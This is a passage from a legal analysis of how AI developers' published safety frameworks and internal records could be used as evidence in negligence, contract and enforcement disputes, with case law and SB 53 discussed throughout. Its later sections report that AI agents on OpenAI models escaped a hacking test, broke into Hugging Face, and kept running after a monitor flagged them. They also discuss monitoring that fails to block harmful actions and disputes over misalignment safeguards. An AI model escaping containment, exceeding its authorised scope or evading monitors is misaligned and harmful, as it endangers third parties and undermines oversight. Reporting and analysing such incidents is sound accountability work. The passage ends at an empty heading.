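In a dispute about breach, a promise to take "appropriate measures" adds little, because negligence law already requires reasonable care. According to Lawfare, courts look to sources such as precedent and expert scientific opinion to decide what care was reasonable. Jurors would need much the same evidence to decide which measures were appropriate. If they think the developer's safeguards were reasonable, they are unlikely to find them inappropriate, so the hospital gains little by arguing that the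 safeguards were both unreasonable and inappropriate.

A promise of appropriate safeguards in an SB 53 framework could matter more to the California Attorney General. A negligence claim requires an injury, but a penalty under SB 53 does not, so the promise could give the state something close to a duty of reasonable care that it can enforce before anyone is hurt. The Attorney General would have to persuade a court that "appropriate" is specific enough to enforce, and the developer would answer that it had left itself to decide which safeguards are appropriate. Stelling and colleagues say it is legally unclear what counts as a violation of a company's own framework.

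If a court found the promise definite enough to form part of a contract, a business customer might also be able to claim lost profits, which courts often exclude in negligence cases. Even a promise that sounds empty would help the hospital show that the developer had foreseen a cyberattack.

The surrounding text can also make "appropriate" more definite. OpenAI says its safeguards are meant to reduce risks to "acceptable levels" and that it documents why it considers the remaining risks acceptable. The document is supposed to cover reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification might no longer hold. If OpenAI had released a model without writing this document, a jury would not have to decide which safeguards were appropriate to find that OpenAI had departed from its framework.

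### The incentive to write vaguely

If plaintiffs can use specific promises against the companies that made them, lawyers will be tempted to advise vaguer ones. A developer without a filter is in a worse legal position if it promised one than if it promised "appropriate safeguards", even though its model is equally dangerous either way. The Indiana Supreme Court had the same concern about store manuals in *Wright*.

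Businesses often welcome precise rules because uncertainty about negligence can be expensive. Kaplow explains that liability for negligence is all-or-nothing. If a company causes $100 million in harm, it can owe the full amount if it fell slightly short of reasonable care, and nothing if it met that standard. Companies that do not know exactly how much care is required may therefore take too much, although great uncertainty can also lead them to take too little.

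Writing a precise framework does not remove this uncertainty, because a court can find a developer negligent even if it kept every promise. A statute could protect companies that meet a stated threshold, but a company cannot grant itself that protection. It can only show the jury a good test score, which helps less. Specific promises are therefore not worth making for a company concerned only with its legal defense.

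The penalties in SB 53 add little to the incentive. According to a California Legislature analysis of the bill, the amount depends on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million. Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* (2026) points out that this may be trivial for the companies covered. Even for the smallest of them, with revenue just above $500 million, the maximum for one violation is about 0.2% of annual revenue.

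Private lawsuits under existing law could cost far more. Lawfare notes that courts often treat the violation of a safety statute as strong or even conclusive evidence of negligence if the statute was designed to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. A plaintiff could argue that a developer that broke its SB 53 framework also broke the statute. The hospital's argument might well fail, because the Act is aimed at much larger disasters. But a cautious lawyer would see the risk as a reason to keep ambitious promises out of the framework that the Act requires.

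Developers also have reasons to be specific. Their employees need usable instructions, and Stelling and colleagues argue that companies often respond to public assessments, particularly when their reputation affects recruitment or relations with regulators. A company that committed only to "appropriate" measures would do badly in such assessments.

Evidence from other industries is indirect. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insurance for AI agents, reports that after an incident, fear of liability sometimes leads insurers and their customers to hire lawyers instead of safety engineers, and that companies bury the findings "to avoid creating evidence of negligence". The paper cites evidence of this in cyber insurance and predicts the same for AI. This makes it more plausible that developers would avoid writing promises that could be used against them in court. But burying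 an investigator's report is different from weakening a published policy, which customers and journalists can compare with the previous version.

Kaplow also mentions the suggestion that doctors practise overly defensive medicine because they fear malpractice suits. If developers reacted the same way, they would add safeguards, and they might make their promises vaguer at the same time. A vaguer framework is therefore only weak evidence that a company has become less careful.

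### Separate compliance and voluntary documents

The best evidence that AI developers respond to this incentive is that Anthropic and OpenAI each keep a legal compliance document separate from a more ambitious policy of their own. Shortly before SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would use a new Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with that law and other regulations. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from 2023, would remain voluntary and describe what the company thinks best practice should be, "even when that goes beyond or otherwise differs from current regulatory requirements".

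A company that wanted to limit its exposure under SB 53 would do this, because the voluntary document would be harder for the state to enforce. OpenAI's compliance document fits this explanation in one respect. Two of its clearest deadlines, for reviewing the framework every 12 months and publishing material changes within 30 days, closely follow deadlines in SB 53. OpenAI mostly writes "appropriate" when it describes its choice of safeguards, for which the Act sets no particular standard.

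The separate compliance document also has innocent explanations. OpenAI says its Preparedness Framework is partly meant to advance the science of managing severe risks, so it may define catastrophic risk differently from the law and does not depend on legal thresholds for computing power. The compliance document also has to satisfy the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and OpenAI assigns responsibility for California and Europe to different companies in its group, so it makes sense to cover these matters separately. OpenAI openly describes the document as "designed to meet the baseline legal requirements", so its lack of ambition is unsurprising. The document also includes detailed descriptions of dangerous capabilities, which a company trying to say as little as possible would probably have left out.

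Anthropic's public position also suggests that it isn't simply trying to avoid enforcement. It endorsed SB 53, praised the law for preventing companies from quietly abandoning their commitments, and proposed a federal law that would make it illegal for a lab to lie about compliance with its framework. But it wants that federal law to be flexible and not to "lock in specific technical approaches", which would leave companies considerable freedom to decide how specific their commitments are.

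xAI and Google loosened their wording in August and September 2025, around the time SB 53 became law. The timing suggests that liability played a part, but competition or technical experience could equally explain the changes. Comparing each company's voluntary policy with its compliance document over several years would be more informative. If the voluntary policies became more precise while the compliance documents stayed vague on the same subjects, liability would be the most likely explanation.

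Separating the documents gives a developer only limited protection, because the hospital could still offer either one as evidence of negligence. SB 53's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk also covers statements outside the compliance document, so the Attorney General could use it against a false claim in the voluntary one. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for more detail on how the company governs deployment. The state could argue that this reference makes the appendix part of the framework OpenAI must legally follow.

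## Do statements of goals, aspirations and best efforts count as evidence of care?

A published goal can be evidence in a negligence case even if it promises nothing. It is usually poor evidence of how much care the law required, but it can be good evidence that a developer foresaw a danger and knew of a precaution. Developers will prefer to cite cases about corporate codes of conduct, in which courts have often dismissed claims because the company's words were only aspirational. Most of those decisions depended on requirements that negligence law doesn't have.

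### Codes of conduct in securities cases

When misconduct at a public company comes to light and its share price falls, investors sometimes sue for securities fraud, arguing that the company's code of conduct misled them. They must show, among other things, that the company made a false or misleading statement and that it was material, meaning a reasonable investor would have considered it important. Courts treat puffery as immaterial.

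In *Retail Wholesale v. Hewlett-Packard* (2017), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, rejected a claim of this kind. Hewlett-Packard had promoted its ethical standards, and its chief executive, Mark Hurd, resigned after the company concluded that he had broken its code. The court held that a code of conduct is inherently aspirational. A company uses one to set out how it wants its people to behave, without claiming that they all do, so one executive's violation did not make the code false. The judges were also reluctant to penalize a company for having a code when securities regulation effectively required one.

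The Second Circuit, which covers New York, reached a similar result in *Singh v. Cigna Corp.* (2019). Cigna, a health insurer, had written in its code that it was "so important" for employees to report financial information lawfully, and that "we have a responsibility to act with integrity in all we do". A government audit then found that the company had not complied with certain Medicare and Medicaid requirements. The court called the code's statements "a textbook example of 'puffery'". Judge Colleen McMahon discussed the decision three months later in *In re Signet Jewelers Ltd. Sec. Litig.* (2019).

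McMahon had allowed a claim based on a code to proceed in November 2018, and she declined to reverse that decision after *Cigna*. Signet, a jewelry company, had stated in its code that it based employment decisions "solely" on merit, disciplined people who broke the rules, and gave employees confidential ways to report concerns. The investors alleged that Signet's managers made women's promotions depend on whether they accepted sexual demands, and retaliated against women who reported harassment. The allegations drew on about 250 declarations from nearly 200 employees. Signet's shares fell 13% within two days after the declarations became public.

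McMahon gave two main reasons for treating Signet differently from Cigna. Signet's statements were specific enough for the alleged conduct to contradict them directly, whereas Cigna had only declared that honesty and compliance were important. Signet had also allegedly pointed to its policies to reassure investors who already knew about a discrimination lawsuit. McMahon still dismissed the claims about Signet's statements on consumer trust and the importance of its employees, which she considered too vague.

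She was deciding only whether the claim could continue, so she had to assume that the allegations were true, and no court ruled on them at trial. Signet later settled for $240 million, according to Lightdale, Shapiro and Nguyen. They also report that some courts since *Cigna* have allowed claims over boilerplate that lawyers would normally regard as puffery. Other judges have been stricter. Steptoe's *Puffery in Papa John's Code of Ethics Cannot Support Securities Fraud Claims* describes how Judge Wood dismissed a case in which investors also alleged a culture of sexual harassment. The company's code referred to "honesty, fairness, mutual respect" and similar values, which are much harder to contradict than a statement that a company promotes people solely on merit.

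These cases apply directly to AI developers with public shareholders, such as Google, Meta and Microsoft. If one of them wrote that it cared deeply about safety, investors would probably lose a claim over that statement. They would have a better claim if the company wrote that it tested every model for cyberattack capability after it had stopped doing so. A goal is harder to classify because a company can miss it without having said anything false. But the company might mislead investors if it published a goal it had already abandoned.

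The Ninth Circuit's reluctance to penalize a company for a mandatory code may also help developers that must publish a framework under SB 53. But SB 53 requires those developers to comply with the framework too, which makes it harder to describe the whole document as aspirational.

### A supplier code that created no duty

Investors brought *Hewlett-Packard* and *Cigna*. *Doe v. Wal-Mart* (2009), another Ninth Circuit decision, is closer to the hospital's case because the plaintiffs said that a company had failed to protect them. They worked at factories in China, Bangladesh, Indonesia, Swaziland and Nicaragua that supplied Wal-Mart. Wal-Mart's supply contracts included a code that required suppliers to follow local labor laws and stated that Wal-Mart "will undertake affirmative measures, such as on-site inspection", to implement and monitor the standards. The workers alleged that Wal-Mart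 knew suppliers often broke the code, gave advance notice of 92% of its audits in 2004, and pressured inspectors to write favorable reports.

The court held that Wal-Mart had reserved a right to inspect factories without accepting a duty to do so. The inspection language appeared under the heading "Right of Inspection", in a paragraph that set out consequences for suppliers that broke the standards, such as losing orders, but none for Wal-Mart if it failed to inspect. Because Wal-Mart had not promised the suppliers that it would monitor them, the workers had no promise to enforce as beneficiaries of the contract.

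Their negligence claims failed too. They argued in part that Wal-Mart had undertaken to protect them and therefore had to monitor the factories carefully. The court held that Wal-Mart had only reserved the right to cancel contracts, and that any inspections it made were gratuitous and created no duty. It also found no general duty to prevent suppliers from deliberately mistreating their workers.

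The court's reading of the code is debatable, since "will undertake" normally introduces a promise. But Adams Drafting's *Wal-Mart Case Raises Issue of Categories of Contract Language*, a commentary on the decision, found the result sensible. The decision favors developers that write "we will" in a document whose structure suggests something weaker than a promise. Anthropic could cite it in a dispute over the "We will" in its table of plans.

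*Doe* is less useful to a developer that already owes a duty. A store owes its customers reasonable care whether or not it has a manual, so the jury in *Wright* could consider the manual when deciding whether Wal-Mart had breached that duty. The factory workers in *Doe* needed the code to create the duty. The hospital should therefore base its claim on the developer's own decision to release a dangerous model, and use the framework only as evidence. If a court treated the case as one about failing to control criminals, *Doe* would be a serious obstacle. *Doe* applies California law, but California courts do not have to follow a federal court's interpretation of it.

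### Best efforts and reasonable efforts

A company can also promise to try to do something without promising to succeed, and contract law treats that promise as a real obligation. *Farnsworth on Contracts*, a leading treatise quoted in Mondaq's *Best Efforts and Endeavours*, contrasts best efforts with the duty of good faith that every contract includes. Good faith is mainly about honesty and fairness, while best efforts "has diligence as its essence" and is more demanding.

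The leading American case on best efforts is *Bloor v Falstaff Brewing Corporation*. In 1972 Falstaff bought the Ballantine beer brands for $4 million plus a royalty of 50 cents on every barrel sold over the next six years. According to the trial court's opinion, Falstaff promised to "use its best efforts to promote and maintain a high volume of sales". The seller needed this promise because its royalties depended on sales. Falstaff lost money on Ballantine, and after a new owner took control of Falstaff in 1975, the company cut the brand's advertising budget from about $1 million a year to $115,000. Ballantine's sales fell sharply while Falstaff's finances improved.

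In *Bloor v. Falstaff Brewing Corporation*, Friendly (1979) agreed on appeal with the trial judge that Falstaff had broken its promise. Best efforts did not require Falstaff to bankrupt itself for Ballantine, and the company could give reasonable weight to its own interests. But it had to fairly consider how its pursuit of profit would affect Ballantine's sales. The seller did not have to identify exactly what Falstaff should have done. Once the seller had shown that Falstaff was indifferent to the brand's sales, Falstaff had to prove that it could have done nothing significant without financial disaster.

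Courts do not reliably rank efforts clauses by how much they demand, although "reasonable efforts" sounds less demanding than "best efforts" and lawyers often draft contracts as if it were. Salem (2018) discusses five such phrases used in Delaware contracts: good faith, reasonable, best, commercially reasonable and diligent efforts. In *Williams v. Energy Transfer* (2017), for example, the Delaware Supreme Court treated both "commercially reasonable efforts" and "reasonable best efforts" in a merger agreement as requiring the parties to take all reasonable steps to complete the deal. A company that chooses the weaker-sounding phrase may therefore gain little.

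Norton Rose Fulbright's *Commercial Division Update* reports that New York courts disagree about whether an efforts clause must include objective criteria for judging the efforts to be enforceable. If a developer promised a business customer "best efforts to prevent misuse" without saying how those efforts would be measured, the customer's ability to enforce the promise might depend on which New York court heard the case. If the court enforced the clause, the customer could follow *Bloor* and try to show that the developer had made no serious attempt to prevent misuse.

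The hospital has no contract to enforce. In a negligence case, a developer that tried as hard as it could is still liable if a reasonably careful company would have done better or would not have released the model.

### What a goal can prove in a negligence case

The investors in *Cigna* lost because a reasonable investor would not have relied on the code. The hospital offers the developer's words to prove what the developer knew, so it does not have to show that anyone relied on them. The developer therefore cannot defeat this use by calling the words puffery.

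Vague statements still prove little. Jurors learn nothing about cyberattacks from "Safety is central to our mission." Before the attack, the developer could instead have written, "By June 2027, we aim to detect and block accounts that use our models to attack hospitals." Jurors could then infer that it foresaw such attacks, knew that monitoring accounts might stop them, and thought it could build a monitoring system.

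These facts matter because courts often explain reasonable care by comparing the burden of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. Judge Learned Hand expressed this comparison as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A company is negligent if it omits a precaution whose burden, *B*, is less than the probability of harm, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*. If the precaution would reduce the probability of harm but not eliminate it, *P* is the size of the reduction.

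Suppose monitoring would cost the developer $2 million a year and an attack would cause $100 million in harm. If monitoring cut the annual chance of an attack from 5% to 2%, it would prevent an expected $3 million of harm each year, and the developer should have paid for it. If it cut the chance only to 4%, it would prevent an expected $1 million, and under the formula the developer would not have had to pay for it. The published goal helps to prove that the developer knew about the danger and about monitoring, but the hospital would still need experts to establish how much monitoring would have reduced the risk.

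A target date can help the developer. If the developer aimed to finish the system in June 2027 and the attack happened that March, it can argue that the technology was not ready and that reasonable care did not yet require the system. The hospital can reply that the developer could have paid people to review suspicious accounts in the meantime, or delayed the release.

The date of publication also matters. A goal published before the release can show what the developer knew when it decided to proceed. A goal published after the attack is weaker evidence of that knowledge, and the developer may try to exclude it under Federal Rule of Evidence 407. The rule bars plaintiffs from using safety measures taken after an injury to prove negligence, but not for other purposes, such as proving that a precaution was feasible if the defendant disputes it. The developer would have to persuade the judge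 that announcing a goal counts as taking a measure.

Developers may also want jurors to see their goals as evidence that they took safety seriously. Stated goals alone are weak evidence of care, because the jury has to judge what the developer did. Records of money spent, tests completed and safeguards installed would be far more persuasive.

### Is it unfair to use ambition against a developer?

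The developer will reply that it should not be worse off for aiming higher than the law requires. If jurors treat every missed goal as negligence, a company that publishes ambitious goals runs a greater legal risk than an equally careful competitor that publishes none. The Indiana Supreme Court accepted much of this argument in *Wright*.

The argument is stronger for goals than for store rules, because a useful goal is one that a company might miss. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) says that Roadmap goals should act as a "forcing function", meaning that publishing them should push employees to do difficult work, which can conflict with "immediate competitive and commercial priorities". Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of responsible scaling policies, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that a forcing function does not need ironclad commitments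 and can work because falling short would be embarrassing. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes Anthropic's statement that missing its goals would "reflect poorly" on it. If missing them also led to lawsuits, companies would have an incentive to write their goals vaguely too.

This is a good argument against treating a goal as the standard of care. It is much weaker against using the goal to prove knowledge, because the hospital does not need to argue that the developer should have met the goal. A developer that published nothing could not plead ignorance either, so publishing the goal mainly makes the hospital's case easier to prove.

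That is still a disadvantage, and jurors may not keep the two uses separate. If they hear that a company wanted a safeguard and never built it, some will conclude that the company was careless. The developer can ask the judge to instruct jurors to consider the goal only as evidence of knowledge. It can also ask the judge to exclude the goal, which the judge may do if the risk of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value as evidence. Exclusion seems more likely if the developer does not dispute that it foresaw the attack, because the hospital would then have less need for the evidence.

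The developer also has to show that its goal went beyond ordinary care, and calling the plan "ambitious" would not be enough to show this. If the developer had no way to identify dangerous accounts and set a goal of acquiring one, it may only have been trying to catch up with careful competitors.

### Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap

In the October 2026 version of its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic aims to build a system by January 1, 2027 that investigates attacks with little or no human involvement, starting with potential cyberattacks on some of its products. Anthropic explains that it has "already seen coordinated, sophisticated efforts to misuse our systems for espionage", and that stopping them takes more than blocking individual outputs and can require investigating patterns across many users.

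If the developer in the hospital example had published this passage before the attack, it could help the hospital's case. The target date is a goal, but the sentence about espionage is a statement of fact. The developer would have acknowledged that sophisticated attackers were already misusing its models and that filtering individual outputs was not enough. The developer's strongest reply would be that automated investigation did not exist yet, but it would also need evidence that its existing investigations were reasonable.

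Some other passages in the Roadmap are closer to commitments. For example, Anthropic first says that it plans to maintain or improve its existing protections against weapons misuse, and then that it "can and will maintain the rigor of our protections". A court following McMahon's approach would examine each statement separately, rather than treat them all as aspirations just because they appear in a document about goals.

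A plan described as non-binding can also be useful as evidence. In October 2024, Anthropic published what it called "non-binding descriptions" of safeguards it planned to introduce. The safeguards included monitoring systems that would scan content with a simpler model and pass anything suspicious to a more advanced one. Although a customer could not reasonably treat this description as a promise, a plaintiff could use it to show that Anthropic knew of this type of monitoring by then.

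Anthropic has also changed several goals and published its reasons. In May 2026 it postponed the first phase of its "moonshot" security projects from May 15 to September 30 to concentrate on broader security improvements, which it expected to improve safety more. In October it reported that it had "broadly achieved" the substance of the first project, a prototype of extremely secure working conditions, but had not focused on matching physical security controls. A plaintiff injured through a physical security failure would quote that admission. Anthropic would cite its explanation as evidence that it had weighed its priorities. Falstaff could offer no comparable explanation in *Bloor*, because it had put its own profits first.

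The history of Anthropic's alignment goal is more favorable to the company. In the May 2026 version of the Roadmap, Anthropic said it would run "a systematic oversight process" over its training data to check it against Claude's constitution, the company's statement of how its models should behave. By October it no longer ran this process routinely, explaining that a trial on a representative sample had found nothing that existing reviews were missing and that a recent repeat had again flagged nothing. On those facts, the abandoned goal would be weak evidence of negligence, because the extra process would probably have prevented no harm. But Anthropic also admitted that it had tested its alignment arguments less extensively than it had intended, and a plaintiff could ask whether more testing would have revealed the problem that caused the injury.

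The Roadmap allows some changes to its goals, but Anthropic says it will "strive to avoid" making them less ambitious simply because it cannot achieve them. If this were in a contract, a court might treat it as a promise of effort and ask, as in *Bloor*, whether the company had seriously tried. In a negligence case, the reason for a change would matter only if it helped show what the company knew or whether its conduct was reasonable.

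A goal can become more useful to plaintiffs after the company achieves it. For example, Anthropic completed a method for finding jailbreaks in October. In 24 comparisons with the best human submission from outside the company, the method won 23 and tied one. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the outsiders took weeks or months. Before October, Anthropic could have said that it was still developing the method. If it now released a model without using the method, and someone exploited a jailbreak that the method would probably have found, Anthropic could no longer argue that the precaution was unavailable. However, the comparisons covered only safeguards against biological weapons, so a hospital suing over a cyberattack would first have to show that the method also worked for cyber misuse.

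## Can internal records and past conduct give vague wording a definite meaning?

Internal records and past conduct can often give vague wording a definite meaning. A developer that promises "appropriate" safeguards has to decide what is appropriate for each model, and it usually records those decisions. A court can use them as evidence of what the company meant and what it was able to do. They are weaker evidence if the developer has faced a question only once or twice, which is still common with AI models. Two disputes in 2026 over OpenAI's Preparedness Framework depended largely on such evidence.

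### Course of performance in contracts

In contract law, past conduct can help give vague wording a definite meaning under a rule called course of performance. The Restatement (Second) of Contracts is an influential summary of American contract law. Under its section 202, if a contract calls for repeated performance, courts give great weight to how one party has performed, as long as the other party knew about it, had a chance to object and did not. Section 1-303 of the Uniform Commercial Code contains much the same test. The Code mainly governs sales of goods and certain financial transactions, so a court would more likely apply the Restatement rule to a contract for online access to an AI model.

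Suppose a developer promised a business customer "appropriate" monitoring for misuse. Every month for two years, it sent the customer a report showing that staff had reviewed each serious alert within 24 hours. If the developer then began taking two weeks to review such alerts, the customer could argue that both sides had treated "appropriate" as meaning review within about a day. The rule can also help the developer. If the reports had always shown two-week delays and the customer had never complained, the customer would struggle to argue that "appropriate" meant review within a day.

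Clear wording normally prevails over conduct, so a developer's habit of responding within 24 hours would not usually shorten a written deadline of 48 hours. Conduct also counts as a course of performance only if the customer knew about it, although a practice the developer kept to itself may still be evidence of what the developer understood its promise to mean. If a term remains ambiguous, courts often choose the meaning less favorable to the party that wrote it, so a developer gains little in a contract case by conceding that its wording was ambiguous.

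### Practice and staff statements in negligence cases

The hospital has no contract, but it can use the developer's past practice to show which precautions the developer knew about and could take. If the developer held back nine releases until an outside team had tried to defeat the safeguards, and then skipped that step for the tenth, jurors could infer that the step was practical. They might also conclude that it was part of what the developer meant by "appropriate". As with the manual in *Wright*, the practice would not set the legal standard.

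Under Federal Rule of Evidence 406, either side can use an organization's routine practice to prove it acted the same way on a particular occasion. A developer that had lost its record of reviewing the attackers' account might try to prove that its staff reviewed thousands of similar alerts in the same way. Judges look for conduct that is close to automatic, so decisions about releasing a few models a year would rarely qualify. Rule 404 also prevents the hospital from using earlier careless releases just to suggest that the developer is careless. The hospital can use them for other purposes, such as proving the developer knew about a weakness.

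Employees' written statements can matter more than the company's published ones. In federal court, a plaintiff can use an employee's statement against the company if it concerned the employee's job and was made while they still worked there. A safety engineer's message that "we always treat 'appropriate' as requiring human review" would satisfy this rule, but a post written after the engineer left the company would not. California's rule is narrower and generally requires that the company had authorized the employee to speak for it.

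The developer cannot use its own past statements so easily. Unless an exception applies, the hearsay rule bars it from offering them to prove that they were true. It would usually need a witness to explain what the company meant, and the hospital could cross-examine that witness.

### Which records exist and how plaintiffs get them

| Record | What it could help prove |
|---|---|
| System card, the safety report a developer publishes with a model | How the developer applied its thresholds to that model |
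| Internal report on safeguards | Why the developer considered its safeguards sufficient |
| Risk report | Which risks the developer accepted, and for what benefits |
| Safety committee minutes | Whether members disagreed about what a threshold meant |
| Log of interpretive decisions | Whether the developer read the same words consistently |
| Monitoring alerts and staff complaints | What employees knew, and when |

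A published record often points to a more detailed internal one. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), for example, describes its section on cyber safeguards as a public summary of an internal Safeguards Report. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, used the full report when it found the safeguards sufficient. At Anthropic, the most useful record might be any log of the Responsible Scaling Officer's judgment calls on how to interpret the policy.

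The hospital would get these records through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over evidence. Federal courts allow discovery of relevant, nonprivileged material if the burden is proportionate to the needs of the case. The hospital could request documents, question employees under oath, and require the company to provide a witness to testify about how it interprets its framework. But it must sue first, and judges sometimes postpone discovery until they decide whether the claim is legally sufficient. A plaintiff who has only the vague public text may therefore lose before seeing the records that would have clarified it.

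State attorneys general can often demand records without suing. In August, the Alabama Attorney General served *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026), which contains 16 requests, on OpenAI under the state's deceptive trade practices law. Alabama asked for all materials on policies meant to keep model evaluations safe, and for the name of every employee who had raised a concern about the safety or security of model testing. It also demanded every earlier version of each document. If a draft framework contained a condition that the final version lacks, a court may infer that the company decided against the condition.

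### What privilege protects

Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to obtain or give legal advice. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the privilege can cover what ordinary employees tell a company's lawyers, but not the underlying facts. If an engineer told the developer's lawyers that a monitor had failed, the hospital could not obtain that message, but it could still ask the engineer under oath whether the monitor had failed. Inviting a lawyer to a safety meeting does not make all the minutes privileged, although the developer could black out the legal advice.

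A separate rule protects documents that a company prepares because it expects litigation, but usually not documents it would have written anyway. For this reason, after a 2019 data breach at Capital One, a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank to hand over an investigator's report, even though its outside lawyers had arranged the investigation. AI developers would have the same difficulty protecting risk reports and safeguards reports, because their own policies call for them whether or not anyone sues.

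A developer could send every question of interpretation to its lawyers, but if it later relied on their advice to justify its conduct, it would generally lose the privilege over that advice. Trade secrets have less protection than legal advice. Judges often order companies to disclose them, with limits on who may see them.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as "high" risk for cybersecurity. The Midas Project argued that this rating required safeguards against misalignment, in which a model works against its developer's intentions. The disputed safeguards apply to OpenAI's internal use of its models.

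In a note in the system card, dated February 5, 2026, OpenAI had said it "recently realized" that its wording was ambiguous and could suggest that a high rating was enough to trigger the safeguards. It said it had meant to require the safeguards only if high cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods.

*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesperson said the model had not demonstrated this autonomy in proxy tests and that internal experts had confirmed the finding. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, had read the relevant documents and wrote that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me". The Midas Project argued that even if the wording was ambiguous, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

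Past practice could not settle this dispute, because OpenAI had never given a model this rating before. The best evidence would be internal records from before February showing who noticed the ambiguity, when they noticed it, and whether earlier plans for a high-risk model had included the safeguards. If a 2025 plan had called the safeguards mandatory without mentioning autonomy, OpenAI's explanation would look like an excuse. If the people who wrote the framework had discussed the autonomy condition at the time, it would be much more convincing. Without such records, a court would have good reason to doubt an interpretation that the company first published when it needed it.

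OpenAI also promised to make the condition more explicit in future versions of the framework. Critics could argue that this change would prove the old text lacked the condition, while OpenAI would call it a clarification.

Both sides could quote the system card even on the autonomy condition. OpenAI wrote that it had no evidence the model had the necessary autonomy. Irregular, an outside security lab, found that the model solved none of the challenges in a benchmark of multi-stage cyber operations. But OpenAI conceded that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy. Elsewhere, it described the model's performance as "suggesting improved long-horizon autonomy" and reported that U.S. government testers had seen the model produce new findings after tens of hours of work.

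OpenAI treated the model as high-risk for cybersecurity because it could not rule out that level of capability, but as lacking long-range autonomy because it had found no evidence of it. A plaintiff could argue that OpenAI should have been as cautious about autonomy as it was about cybersecurity. OpenAI could answer that its practice for rating a model does not determine whether an additional safeguard applies.

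If a court rejected the autonomy condition, OpenAI would have little left to argue. It wrote in the card that its internal monitoring would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report on the risks of internal deployment, because the monitoring was asynchronous and so did not block harmful actions as they happened.

### The Hugging Face breach and the "Critical" threshold

The second dispute began in July 2026, when agents running on two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, escaped a test of their hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI did not find evidence that its agents were responsible until July 20, a week after the attack peaked.

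Critics said that the models had reached "Critical", the highest cyber threshold in the Preparedness Framework. A model reaches this threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems without human help. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

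In a July 2026 article by Nolan on whether OpenAI had crossed its own red lines, Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, said that a plain reading of the threshold suggested the models had crossed it. He acknowledged that the phrase "of all severity levels" left room for dispute. It was unclear whether the flaws in this attack were serious enough, and OpenAI might say that a model also had to exploit something like the core of an operating system. A literal reading of the phrase would make it almost impossible to prove from a single breach that a model had met the exploit test.

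But the phrase does not appear in the attack test. To deny that the models had met that test, OpenAI would have to argue that Hugging Face was not well defended, that the attack was not new, or that the agents had received more than a general goal. The instructions OpenAI gave the agents would be important evidence on the last point. Forlini noted that OpenAI left the specific prompt out of its 37-page report on the incident, but a plaintiff could ask for it in discovery.

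OpenAI's earlier ratings also help define the threshold. Before the breach, OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* said that Sol did not reach Critical because, although it had found bugs and some building blocks of attacks in Chromium and Firefox, it was less reliable at completing attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* gave a similar reason. A plaintiff could argue that, by this reasoning, a model that completes such an attack without human help is Critical, and that OpenAI's agents did so in July.

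OpenAI's best reply is that the research model, not Sol, drove most of the attack. That would defend Sol's rating but would not settle what rating the research model deserved. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about whether the models involved met the Critical standard. In September it called a different model, Astra, the first it had designated Critical, so it evidently had not rated the research model Critical.

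OpenAI was more forthcoming about what had gone wrong. Its August report concluded that alignment had failed as much as security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*. A monitoring tool had flagged the agents' activity on June 27, but the run continued. OpenAI also wrote that organizations should no longer assume that sophisticated cyber operations require "continuous human direction". Critics could cite that sentence to support their view that the attack test had been met, although OpenAI was describing the general threat and not applying its threshold.

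For a victim suing in negligence, the June alert could be more useful than any argument about the threshold, because it is evidence that OpenAI had a warning before the breach, whatever "Critical" means. OpenAI conceded, in hindsight, that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

### How OpenAI rated Astra

OpenAI says Astra was not involved in the breach. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, said that the company could not rule out that Astra was Critical. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that the model had reached that threshold. Astra had scored perfectly on a benchmark for exploiting known flaws. In expert-led tests, it had also found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and combined them into working attacks.

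This decision makes the threshold more definite. OpenAI accepted benchmarks and expert testing on a browser and an operating system as sufficient, and it did not describe separate testing for each severity level. Its opening summary of the threshold also omits "of all severity levels", although it gives the full wording further down. In a later dispute, a plaintiff could argue that OpenAI does not apply the phrase literally. OpenAI could reply that Astra may have qualified under the attack test, since it did not say which test it had relied on.

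The UK government's AI Security Institute later ran its own tests. Its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on December 1, describes testing GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and a later version of Astra, GPT-6.2, with their cyber safeguards turned off. The models were tested on a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). This is some evidence for the Critical rating, since the model had to find its own way into a network whose design had undergone a security review.

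The result came three months after OpenAI's decision, so it did not affect the rating. The institute did not test the research model, so the result is not evidence about that model either.

### What became of the pledge to halt development

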